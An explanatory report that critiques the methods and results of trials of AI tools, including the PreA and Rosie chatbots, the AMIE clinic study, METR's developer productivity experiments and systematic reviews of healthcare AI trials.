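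Basu's more important objection is that a shorter consultation isn't necessarily better, especially when consultations usually last under five minutes. The trial did not measure whether diagnoses were correct, whether patients had to come back or whether anyone came to harm.

Tao and colleagues trained software to tell specialists' notes on PreA patients from their notes on control patients, and it did little better than chance. The numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly either. Tao and colleagues take this as a sign that specialists did not simply adopt the chatbot's suggestions. But if the chatbot's reports had led to better decisions, the notes should have differed somewhat, so the result is also indirect evidence against a large clinical benefit.

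A panel of doctors rated the diagnoses in PreA's reports at 4.49 out of 5 and those in the specialists' notes at 2.49. This comparison included patients whose notes were blank, and it seems to have left out patients whose reports and notes disagreed. A report written to be complete will also nearly always look better than notes typed between four-minute consultations. Two-thirds of the diagnoses in the reports agreed with the notes, but the specialists had read the reports first, so this is weak evidence that PreA was right.

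### Unblinded ratings and an easy comparison

Patients knew whether they had used PreA, and specialists could tell a full report from one that gave only age and sex. Basu points out that two of the three primary outcomes were ratings by these patients and specialists. The specialists' ratings are particularly hard to interpret, because almost any summary of a patient's symptoms is more useful than age and sex alone.

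Basu also criticises Tao and colleagues for reporting this result as a 113% increase. Percentage increases mean very little on a scale that starts at 1. If the scale ran from 0 to 4, the scores would be 0.73 and 2.69, and the same two-point difference would be an increase of 268%.

Tao and colleagues had anticipated the objection about blinding. They argued that the ratings and the recorded times supported the same conclusion, that the notes did not differ between arms, and that consultations in the control arm were of normal length. Basu finds these arguments reasonable but thinks novelty and extra attention could still explain some of the higher ratings.

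The consultation times came from electronic records, and Basu considers them the most reliable of the three outcomes. But the specialists who knew which patients had a report also decided when each consultation ended, and some may have hurried the patients whose history they had already read. Doctors would do the same in ordinary use, so a hospital deciding whether to buy PreA should probably count this as part of the effect.

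The trial did not test the claim that designing a chatbot with local people works better than training it on local data, because every patient who got a chatbot got the same one. The evidence for that claim comes from an earlier simulation, in which Tao and colleagues retrained a copy of PreA on 515 recorded consultations from local clinics and ran both versions on 300 simulated patients. The retrained version gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases, and the panel rated its diagnoses at 2.47 out of 5, against 4.67 for the original. The recorded consultations were very short, and the retrained version probably picked up the doctors' hurried style. This is a good reason not to train a chatbot on rushed consultations, but showing that local people's advice improved PreA would also have required testing a version built without that advice.

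### A chatbot for new and expectant mothers

Rosie is a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy, parenting and babies' development. If a message suggests an emergency, Rosie sends hotline details and a social worker then contacts the user within 24 hours, according to *Rosie, a Health Education Question-and-Answer Chatbot for New Mothers*, a pilot study with 29 women. In the Spanish-language pilot *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, users asked about producing enough milk, headaches in pregnancy, colic and the symptoms of postpartum depression.

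Norell and colleagues published the full trial in *JAMA Network Open* in autumn 2026. They enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups across 49 states and Washington, DC (Gallagher, 2026, *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*). All were at least 14 years old and either pregnant or caring for a baby under six months. Their average age was 32.6, and half had already given birth (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). The pilot had recruited through social media and community organisations.

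Half the participants got Rosie for a year. The other half joined a book club that sent them a children's book every month and let them contact study staff. Norell and colleagues noted that the book club may have narrowed the difference between the groups, since a monthly book and a friendly contact could also help a lonely parent.

Almost everyone in the chatbot arm (98.4%, or 187 people) asked at least one question. But participants earned 50 cents per question, up to $45, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people would use Rosie unpaid. Gallagher also describes a project at a Philadelphia hospital that offered a text-message chatbot to 290 patients after childbirth. Nearly all interacted with it, but only 52% asked a question. Payment may explain much of this difference, though the chatbots and periods of use also differed.

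Judging from the 187 users, the analysis of use covered about 190 people, roughly ten fewer than were assigned to Rosie. If those ten dropped out, attrition in that arm would be about 5%, which is low for a year-long remote study.

### What the null result rules out

The primary outcomes were scores on two standard questionnaires, the GAD-7 for anxiety (0 to 21) and the PHQ-9 for depression (0 to 27), where higher scores mean worse symptoms. After 12 months, the adjusted difference between the chatbot and control arms was 0.10 points for anxiety (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.96) and −0.23 points for depression (−1.05 to 0.59). The chatbot is therefore unlikely to have improved average scores by much more than one point on either scale.

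However, these participants had little room to improve. Their median scores at the start were 2 for anxiety and 3 for depression, and doctors usually regard anything below 5 as minimal. Half of them could not have improved by more than two or three points even if Rosie had removed every symptom.

The trial was too small to show whether Rosie prevented new cases of depression, which are common after a birth. Moderate to severe depression was 1.28 times as common in the chatbot arm, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 2.36, so Rosie could have done anything from preventing almost a third of cases to more than doubling them.

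Among participants who were pregnant when they enrolled, those with Rosie reported 1.40 times as many pregnancy complications as those without it (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.92). The difference did not appear in analyses that used all the surveys over the year. Norell and colleagues list chance and greater awareness of symptoms, which would make mothers more likely to report them, among the possible reasons.

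Heavier users of Rosie slept half an hour longer than lighter users but scored 1.63 points higher for anxiety. Neither figure is strong evidence of the chatbot's effect, because anxious people may ask more questions. The same problem made the comparison of patients examined with the AI stethoscope unreliable.

The primary outcomes also changed. Syfrah's copy of the trial's registration lists them as depression, emergency room visits and the baby's routine check-ups. In the published results, anxiety and depression were primary and emergency visits were secondary. The change didn't turn a failure into a success, so it hardly affects the conclusion about mental health. But a chatbot that answers practical questions seems more likely to affect whether a mother takes her baby to a check-up than how depressed she is a year later.

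### The two trials on PRECIS-2

Tao and colleagues call their trial pragmatic. These rough scores suggest that both trials mixed realistic and artificial features.

| Domain | PreA trial | Rosie trial |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 3: ordinary patients, but only those able to chat by phone and fill in a questionnaire | 4: most English speakers in the groups Rosie was meant for |
| Recruitment | 3: staff approached people in waiting rooms and obtained consent | 2: people volunteered for a paid study |
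| Setting | 4: two busy hospitals with many specialties | 5: participants' own homes across the country |
| Organisation | 3: existing doctors, with research staff in the waiting room | 4: an app that needed no change to anyone's care |
| Flexibility of delivery | 2: one conversation before the visit, with a fixed version | 5: any question at any time |
| Flexibility of adherence | 2: patients completed the chat and doctors had to rate the report | 1: payment for each question |
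| Follow-up | 3: brief questionnaires, with times taken from records | 2: repeated surveys over a year |
| Primary outcome | 3: consultation time matters mainly to hospitals | 4: symptoms matter to patients, though most had few |
| Primary analysis | 4: by assigned arm, without 69 people who left or were removed | 4: by assigned arm, however much people used Rosie |

The comparators differ more than these scores suggest. PreA's control arm received the hospitals' usual care, so the trial can help a hospital decide whether to use PreA. Rosie's control arm joined a book club run by researchers, which few new mothers would normally do. The club gave the control arm some attention too, which suits an explanatory trial, but a health service deciding whether to offer Rosie would learn more from a comparison with the leaflets, websites and general chatbots that mothers already use.

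### A clinic study with no control arm

Google's AMIE also interviews patients before an appointment, but its developers have so far tested it in a clinic only on a small scale. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), patients at a Boston primary care practice chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. The doctor they were due to see got the transcript and a summary. A different doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if the patient seemed distressed or at risk.

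The Lancet published the study in October 2026. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives the final figures as 114 patients enrolled and 98 who completed both the chat and the appointment. The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six.

A study like this shows whether a randomised trial would be practical and safe enough to run. About 86% of those enrolled finished. Recruitment was slow, so the researchers raised the payment from $25 to $50. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits. Those 44 are fewer than half of the 98 visits, so either many doctors did not read the transcript in time or many did not answer, and a trial team would want to know which.

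None of the 98 chats had to be stopped, which is reassuring but limited evidence of safety. When an event does not happen in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n. Here that is 3/98, or about 3%, so as many as one chat in 33 could still need stopping. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnancies and mental health complaints, so its patients were at relatively low risk.

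The study had no control arm, so it cannot show that AMIE improved anything. The title of Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), is therefore optimistic. Patients viewed AI more favourably after the chat, but by then a doctor had also gone over it with them and corrected any mistakes, which may partly explain the change.

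The diagnostic results have a similar weakness. In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one in the patient's chart eight weeks later, according to Brodeur and colleagues. But the doctors treating those patients had AMIE's list before the appointment, and it could have influenced what they wrote in the chart.

### What patients do after the conversation

A chatbot can affect a patient's health mostly by changing what the patient does. Researchers can measure these actions well before any change in health, often from records that clinics already keep.

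| Action | How to measure it | What these studies did |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking care | Hospital or insurance records, with calls to ask about care elsewhere | Rosie: emergency visits, reported by participants |
| Keeping an appointment | The clinic's attendance records | Rosie: postpartum check-ups, reported by participants; AMIE: completed visits, with no comparison |
| Taking a medicine | Pharmacy records of collection; pill counts or blood tests for actual use | Rosie: effective contraception, reported by participants, as the nearest equivalent |
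| Disclosing a symptom | Recordings of consultations in both arms, checked against a separate interview | None directly; Tao and colleagues compared the histories in doctors' notes |

In the Rosie trial, emergency visits were 1.20 times as frequent with the chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.74), and effective contraception was 1.13 times as common (0.96 to 1.32). Neither difference was statistically significant. Postpartum check-ups were 0.96 times as common (0.92 to 1.01). In a trial of this size, such a narrow interval implies that well over 90% of participants had a check-up. That left almost no room for improvement, so this outcome could not have shown a benefit even if Rosie was good at persuading people to go.

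All of these figures depend on people who knew which arm they were in remembering and reporting what they did. Attendance and pharmacy records would avoid this problem. Those records would have been hard to collect from hundreds of clinics in 49 states, but the PreA trial took place at two hospitals with electronic records.

Disclosure is the action that PreA and AMIE can most easily change. A patient may type something they would be embarrassed to say aloud, or remember a drug allergy when asked directly. The transcript shows what the patient told the chatbot, but not whether they would have told the doctor anyway. To find out, researchers could have a nurse interview every patient after the visit, then count how many of the important symptoms the doctors in each arm had learned about. Tao and colleagues found no detectable difference between the arms in the histories that specialists recorded.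 That is discouraging, although many of the specialists wrote very little down.

An increase in an action, such as going to hospital, isn't always an improvement. An additional emergency visit is a success if the chatbot sent a pregnant woman with a severe headache and blurred vision, but a bad outcome if it frightened someone with heartburn into going. A count of visits includes both kinds. Researchers can partly separate them by checking what the hospital found, as long as they set the rules for classifying visits before seeing the results and apply them without knowing which arm the patient was in.

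### Near and distant outcomes

The PreA trial measured consultations minutes after patients finished using the chatbot, while the Rosie trial measured mood a year after people joined. This difference in timing alone could make PreA look more successful, because many things besides a chatbot affect a new mother's mood over a year.

An effect also shrinks at every step between the conversation and the outcome. Suppose a chatbot for people with depression leads an additional 10% of them to tell a doctor about it. If half of those start treatment, and treatment lowers their depression score by 4 points on average, the average effect on everyone given the chatbot is

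0.10 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2 points.

For a difference d in an average score, the sample-size formula from the Nairobi trial becomes

n = 7.85 × 2σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary between people. The confidence interval in the Rosie trial implies a σ of about 4. With d at 0.2, n is 7.85 × 32 / 0.04, or about 6,300 people per arm. If researchers instead counted how many people told a doctor, a rise from 30% to 40% would need only about 350 per arm.

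Chatbots may still be able to improve distant outcomes. Gallagher contrasts the Rosie trial with one by Heinz and colleagues, who gave a therapy chatbot called Therabot to adults with significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points among people on a waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points, respectively.

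Therabot had several advantages over Rosie. Its users were ill enough to improve, it treated their symptoms directly, and the researchers measured the result within weeks. Its control group got nothing while on a waiting list, and people who are waiting may be disappointed or delay seeking other help, which makes almost any treatment look better. The two trials therefore can't show whether Therabot is a better chatbot than Rosie, or whether its benefit would last a year.

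Near outcomes, however, are usually proxies for health. More patients may tell a doctor that they are depressed, but this won't help them if the clinic has no therapist. Measuring both the patient's action and a health outcome helps to locate such a failure. If more patients disclose depression but no more of them get treatment, the problem is probably at the clinic.

A useful next step for PreA would be to count how many patients return to hospital with the same complaint within a month, because specialists who hurry may miss things and send patients home too early. With about 690 patients per arm, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in return visits from, say, 10% to 15%, and most of these visits would appear in the hospitals' own records.

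## Experienced programmers working on their own projects

Programming work comes in separate tasks, so a trial can have the same person do some with AI and others without it, which is hard to arrange in a clinic. The time each task takes is also a useful result in itself. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran such a trial in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who work on software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that AI made the developers slower, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR ran the trial again with newer tools, many developers were so unwilling to work without AI that the result was hard to interpret.

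### How the trial worked

METR looked for developers through its professional networks, online forums and GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Fifty-one developers filled in a survey, and METR chose about 20 who had long experience of their projects. Sixteen of them supplied the data. These 16 had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for new code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

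Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split long ones into pieces of about two hours if possible. For every task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. After they had made both forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.

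When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models for programming at the time. Developers could still use a search engine when AI was forbidden.

The main outcome was the working time developers recorded for each task, including time spent on any changes a colleague requested after reviewing the code. Developers usually recorded their screens too, which let METR check how well they followed the rules. In the recordings METR analysed, developers used no AI assistant in 16% of the 44 from tasks where it was allowed, and used AI in three of the 54 from tasks where it was forbidden. Low uptake therefore can't have diluted the effect much, although it may have done so in the AI stethoscope trial.

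### Randomising tasks instead of people

METR randomised tasks rather than developers, so each of the 16 developers worked under both conditions and differences in skill largely cancelled out. If it had randomised the developers, each arm would have had only eight people, and one unusually fast programmer could have changed the result.

Fixing the list of tasks before randomizing them also gave METR a more trustworthy outcome measure. Earlier trials in real workplaces had counted lines of code or completed code changes. AI can raise both counts without helping developers get more done, because it may write longer code or lead them to split one change into several.

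The Nairobi investigators randomised clinicians to avoid contamination, which is probably a smaller problem in programming, since advice about one bug seldom helps with the next. But METR's design requires every developer to work without AI on about half of their tasks, and this requirement caused most of the second trial's problems.

Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to adjust for the difficulty of each task:

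log T = a + b × A + d × log F + error

Here T is the time the task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The proportional change in time is e^b − 1. AI could not have influenced the forecasts, because developers made them before the coin flip.

Tasks took 34% longer with AI allowed on a simple comparison of averages, and 19% longer after the adjustment. Most of the difference between these figures arose because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be somewhat harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the others.

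### Slower work that felt faster

| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecasts | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts' forecasts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecasts before each task | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimates after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

In a later post, METR (2026) gave a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the increase in completion time. Because the interval includes increases as small as 2%, the evidence that AI slowed the developers down is only moderately strong. The evidence against their own forecast of a 24% saving is much stronger, because that figure is far outside the interval.

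Many hours of using the tools did little to correct the developers' estimates. The developers never did the same task both ways, so they could only guess how long an AI-assisted task would have taken without AI. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may seem quicker. Health workers in Kano, who nearly always thought the LLM had helped, may have made a similar misjudgement.

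The developers were better at telling which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and it slowed them down most on tasks where they expected it to save the least time.

In the recordings, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when AI was allowed, but they had to write prompts, wait for replies and check the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes from Cursor's AI, and more than half of them said they often had to make major corrections to AI-written code.

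### Few developers and familiar code

The sample of 16 developers is small, and Becker and colleagues say they never claimed it was typical of programmers. The study randomly assigned tasks, not people, so the published interval mainly describes the uncertainty for these 16 developers. A method that also allows for the choice of developers gave a somewhat wider interval, which may well include no effect because the published one starts at only 2%. About three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so one or two extreme cases did not produce the result.

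The developers also knew their projects unusually well, and Becker and colleagues think this probably contributed to the slowdown. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they had done often. One developer complained that the model lacked information about an unusual case that required keeping a particular line of code. Another, using a version-control feature for the first time, thought AI had saved him three hours.

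Earlier trials with less familiar work found that AI saved programmers a lot of time. In a trial by Peng and colleagues, programmers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI reduced the time it took by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. These results are compatible with METR's because a set task is new to everyone, while developers working on their own projects have years of knowledge that the AI lacks.

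Strict standards for new code probably mattered as well. In early tests, AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out documentation and tests. Later models still produced code that passed tests but wasn't usable. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that recent AI agents wrote and that passed a standard programming benchmark.

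### Practice with the tools

Almost all the developers (93%) had used chatbots such as ChatGPT before the trial, but only 44% had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues found few signs that more practice would have turned the slowdown into a time saving. AI slowed developers who already knew Cursor about as much as the others, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI hardly changed the result.

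The main exception was the only developer who reported more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, who was about 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down, and including him lowered the estimated time saving for developers with more than 50 hours of experience to about zero. Two developers are too few to show how much practice helps, and the tools were too new for anyone in the trial to have used them for years.

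Some of the METR developers said they had used AI more than was sensible because they were in a study about AI. Those who reported experimenting with it, or using it as much as possible, slowed down more than those who used it normally, but the groups were too small for a clear conclusion. The developers could have stopped using AI when it wasn't helping, as they could outside the study, but they seem not to have noticed that it was slowing them down.

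### What completion time leaves out

A slower tool may still be worth using if it makes the work easier or the result better. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests they valued something about it, though some may still have believed it saved time. They may also have done more within each task. With AI allowed, they wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the task, though this could be due to chance, and longer code isn't necessarily better. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, so the extra work doesn't seem to explain the slowdown.

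Becker and colleagues saw no obvious difference in the quality of the finished code. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review when AI was allowed and 9 minutes when it was forbidden, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The main outcome of METR's trial did not count reviewers' time, which can matter more to a company than to one programmer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a non-randomised study, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' output rose less than the coding gains would suggest. With AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision.

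### How pragmatic the trial was

These rough PRECIS-2 scores treat the trial as a guide for experienced programmers in general.

| Domain | Score and reason |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | 2: experienced contributors to large, established projects |
| Recruitment | 1: outreach, screening and $150 an hour |
| Setting | 5: developers' own projects and computers |
| Organisation | 3: free Cursor subscriptions, a training call and occasional tips |
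| Flexibility of delivery | 5: any AI tool, used in any way |
| Flexibility of adherence | 3: AI was optional when allowed, but METR enforced the ban |
| Follow-up | 2: screen recordings, notes on each task and interviews |
| Primary outcome | 4: time spent on real work, without its value |
| Primary analysis | 4: completed tasks by assigned condition |

The ban on AI made the comparison more explanatory, because working without AI was already unusual for some programmers.

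Dropped tasks may weaken the analysis. Developers ran out of time for seven tasks with AI forbidden and six with AI allowed. They chose to abandon another 24, most often because the tasks were too hard, and told METR that the AI rule had not influenced these decisions. Among developers who finished everything they had committed to, the slowdown was 21%.

### Developers who would not work without AI

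METR began a second trial in August 2025, using the same design but paying developers $50 an hour. Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial. By then, many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported results from more than 800 tasks but considered them an unreliable measure of the tools' effect.

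| Group | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025: 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025: 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later estimates is significantly different from zero. But a standard calculation suggests that the change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is larger than chance alone would usually produce. Better tools are the obvious explanation, but more practice and differences between the ten programmers who returned and the six who did not could also have contributed.

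Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Others joined but withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, as 30% to 50% of developers reported in METR's surveys. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

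METR thinks the main reason was that developers now expected more from AI, although the lower pay probably made them less willing to accept the ban. The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. Nobody raised it during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that he would be unlikely to join another such study because of the ban.

### How withheld tasks bias the estimate

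To see the effect of withholding, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI helps a little with six of them and a lot with the other four.

| | Time without AI | Time with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks that AI helps a little | 600 minutes | 570 minutes | 5% |
| Four tasks that AI helps a lot | 400 minutes | 160 minutes | 60% |
| All ten tasks | 1,000 minutes | 730 minutes | 27% |

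If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of about 5%, even though AI would save 27% across all the work. The trial keeps its internal validity, because the coin flips still make the comparison fair for the submitted tasks, but it loses external validity. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

More generally, if w is the share of the work that developers withhold, measured by the time it would take without AI, then

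true saving = (1 − w) × (saving on submitted tasks) + w × (saving on withheld tasks).

In the example, this is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 60% = 27%. The new developers in METR's second trial saved 4% of their time on the tasks they submitted. If they withheld a tenth of their work, and AI would have halved the time that work took, the true saving would be about 9%. If they withheld a third, it would be about 19%. METR knows how many developers withheld tasks but not how much work those tasks represented, so it can't tell which figure is closer.

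*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, tried a similar correction. The overall time saving was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD calculated a saving of 20% by assuming that half of the relevant work was missing and that AI helped with it about as much as in the most favourable parts of the data. TFD chose these assumptions to see how large the effect of selection might be, not to give a best estimate.

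In the second trial, some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip had forbidden AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Because this happened after the coin flip, it could bias even the comparison of submitted tasks. If developers gave up on the hardest tasks when they couldn't use AI, the tasks they did finish would make working without AI look faster than it was.

Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Developers would understate the time saved if they counted all of the agent's running time, or overstate it if they forgot time they spent supervising the agent.

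### Which tasks should count

Including the withheld tasks would not necessarily give the right answer either. A developer might never do a task that takes 2 hours with AI if it would take 20 hours by hand. Counting it as 18 hours saved would exaggerate the benefit if the result isn't worth 20 hours of work.

In a note on this problem, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, so the engineer writes four documents and eight changes a day. The original day's work would now take six hours, which makes the engineer 8 / 6 = 1.33 times as productive. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which makes the engineer 12 / 8 = 1.5 times as productive.

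The value of the work should increase by a factor somewhere between the two. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, a factor of 1.41. The gap between the two figures widens as AI gets better at some tasks. If a code change took five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the two figures would be 1.67 and 3, and value would increase by a factor of 2.24.

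This ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps them with each task and choose their work accordingly. The developers in the first trial knew which tasks suited AI but not whether it was saving them time, so the order could differ in practice.

### Later estimates

METR has since turned to methods that don't require people to stop using AI. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers (METR, 2026). The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, which would mean tasks taking 67% less time. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

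These figures are much higher than any of the trial results. Tools had improved in the meantime, and the survey covered other kinds of work. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and in the first trial such estimates were off by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also checked two people who had published their work and claimed at least a tenfold increase, and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

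METR also considered other kinds of experiment. Randomising developers instead of tasks would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more developers might refuse to join if they could be assigned to work entirely without AI. Shorter trials with better pay might persuade them, but the control group becomes more expensive as working without AI gets slower relative to working with it. Giving everyone the same set task prevents developers from withholding tasks, but it tests them on work they did not choose.

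METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, reports a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight working hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody had to work without AI, which removed that reason for refusing to take part. But the 1.8 compares two AI models on one set task, whereas the 19% slowdown in 2025 came from comparing AI with no AI on developers' own projects.

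## What reviews of AI trials show

AI was clearly useful in some of the trials described so far, such as MASAI and EAGLE, but not in others, such as TRICORDER and the Rosie trial. Systematic reviews, which look for every trial that meets set criteria, give a more favourable impression. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases for randomised trials published from January 2015 to January 2026 and included 54. It classed 40 (74.1%) as positive, nine as neutral, four as mixed and one as negative.

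A trial qualified if it tested AI on real patients in routine or nearly routine care and the arms differed in their use of AI. The reviewers did not apply these rules strictly. They included a trial in which 20 trainee doctors interviewed simulated patients and another in which an AI tutor taught surgical skills to medical students, and classed both as positive. In 12 of the 54 trials, the control arm got nothing or was on a waiting list, which is easy to beat, as in the Therabot trial. Median follow-up was only about 12 weeks.

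### The limits of counting successes

Adding up favourable and unfavourable results is called vote counting. It gives a trial with 20 participants the same weight as one with 20,000, and the total doesn't show how large the benefits were.

Vote counting can also lead reviewers to classify trials differently when their statistical support differs only slightly. In one of the 54 trials, a chatbot raised the share of smokers who quit from 18.8% to 26.0% (p = 0.05), and the reviewers classed the trial as positive. In another trial of similar size, software raised adenoma detection from 65.0% to 71.4% (p = 0.09), and the reviewers classed the trial as mixed.

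A count of successful trials can even hide a real benefit. Suppose a tool raises a success rate from 50% to 55%, and 20 teams each test it on 360 patients. Each trial has only about a 16% chance of a statistically significant result, so about three would likely succeed and 17 fail. Pooling all 7,200 patients would give a 99% chance of detecting the benefit. Ceccarelli and colleagues had good reason not to pool their trials, which used at least 30 different outcome measures, but their 74.1% is therefore not an estimate of how much AI helps.

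The percentage of positive trials also depends on judgement. The reviewers report 40 positive trials in their abstract but list 39 in their table, and their totals for three types of AI add up to 41. They classed a trial of AI-supported therapy for back pain as positive because the therapy was no worse than ordinary telephone therapy, but they classed a trial of an AI diabetes-prevention coach as neutral even though the coach passed the same kind of test. Treating all four such trials in the table alike would give between 37 and 41 positive results, or 69% to 76%.

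Poor methods don't fully explain the high success rate. According to the review's tables, 13 of the 16 trials at low risk of bias were positive, as were 15 of the 26 with some concerns and 11 of the 12 at high risk. But a well-run trial may not measure something important to patients, and the low-risk group includes both the simulated interviews and the surgical tutor.

### Process measures counted as successes

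Many of the successes were changes in how people worked or used a product. In one trial, therapists with an AI platform submitted their notes after 14 hours instead of 69, but their patients' clinical outcomes did not differ significantly. In another, older people with chronic pain started their morning routines more often with a personalised voice assistant (74% against 58%). A third system prompted clinicians to add missing diagnoses to patients' records. They added 4.6 times as many as usual, but measures of the quality of care did not improve significantly.

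These results can still be useful, since a clinic that wants its notes sooner should measure when they arrive. But they are not evidence of better health, and Ceccarelli and colleagues acknowledge that several of their positive results are based on such measures.

A few trials found benefits that patients would care about. Among 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan, 3.6% died within 90 days when doctors received AI warnings based on ECGs, compared with 4.3% when they did not (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Another trial found 38% lower odds of death from pneumonia with AI decision support, though the reviewers rated it at high risk of bias.

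### Alerts that interrupt clinicians

Fifteen of the 54 trials tested AI that predicts risks or recommends decisions. Ceccarelli and colleagues noticed that in the trials with disappointing results, the AI often gave clinicians an interrupting alert or an additional risk score, which they had to act on. For example, clinicians accepted only 22.1% of the alerts about missing diagnoses. AI built into an established routine seemed to do better, as in the pneumonia trial and in one where AI prompted cancer doctors to discuss patients' wishes about serious illness.

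The reviewers call this pattern an inference, because no trial randomly assigned clinicians to receive the same advice in different ways. The successful cancer trial doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because it also used prompts that doctors had to act on. EAGLE's emails and the Taiwanese warnings required action too, yet both trials had positive results. The reviewers left those two trials out of the comparison because they had classed them separately, as AI that recognises patterns in images and signals. The review therefore doesn't show that alerts as such are the problem, although clinicians do ignore many of them.

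### Decision support in primary care

In *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) separated diagnostic performance, changes in care and patient outcomes instead of giving a single tally. They looked for studies published from 2011 to 2025 in which clinicians used a decision support tool with real primary care patients. Of the 24 they found, only 10 involved AI, and six of those were randomised trials. The Nairobi trial by Agweyu and colleagues came out too late to be included.

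| What the studies measured | AI studies | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic performance | 2 | Good for melanoma, moderate for glaucoma |
| New diagnoses | 2 | More cases of weak hearts (EAGLE); no more cases of dementia with AI alone |
| Changes in care | 4 | Some improvements, often hard to attribute to the AI |
| Patient outcomes | 2 | No demonstrated benefit |

The glaucoma software detected 65% of cases among the 277 of 414 participants whose eye images it could analyse. If glaucoma was equally common among the other participants, the software detected about 43% of all cases (0.65 × 277 / 414).

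In the dementia trial, clinics that used AI to scan health records diagnosed no more cases than clinics without it. Clinics that combined the AI with a questionnaire for patients diagnosed more (15.4% of patients against 12.4%). However, no clinics used the questionnaire alone, so the questionnaire may account for the whole increase.

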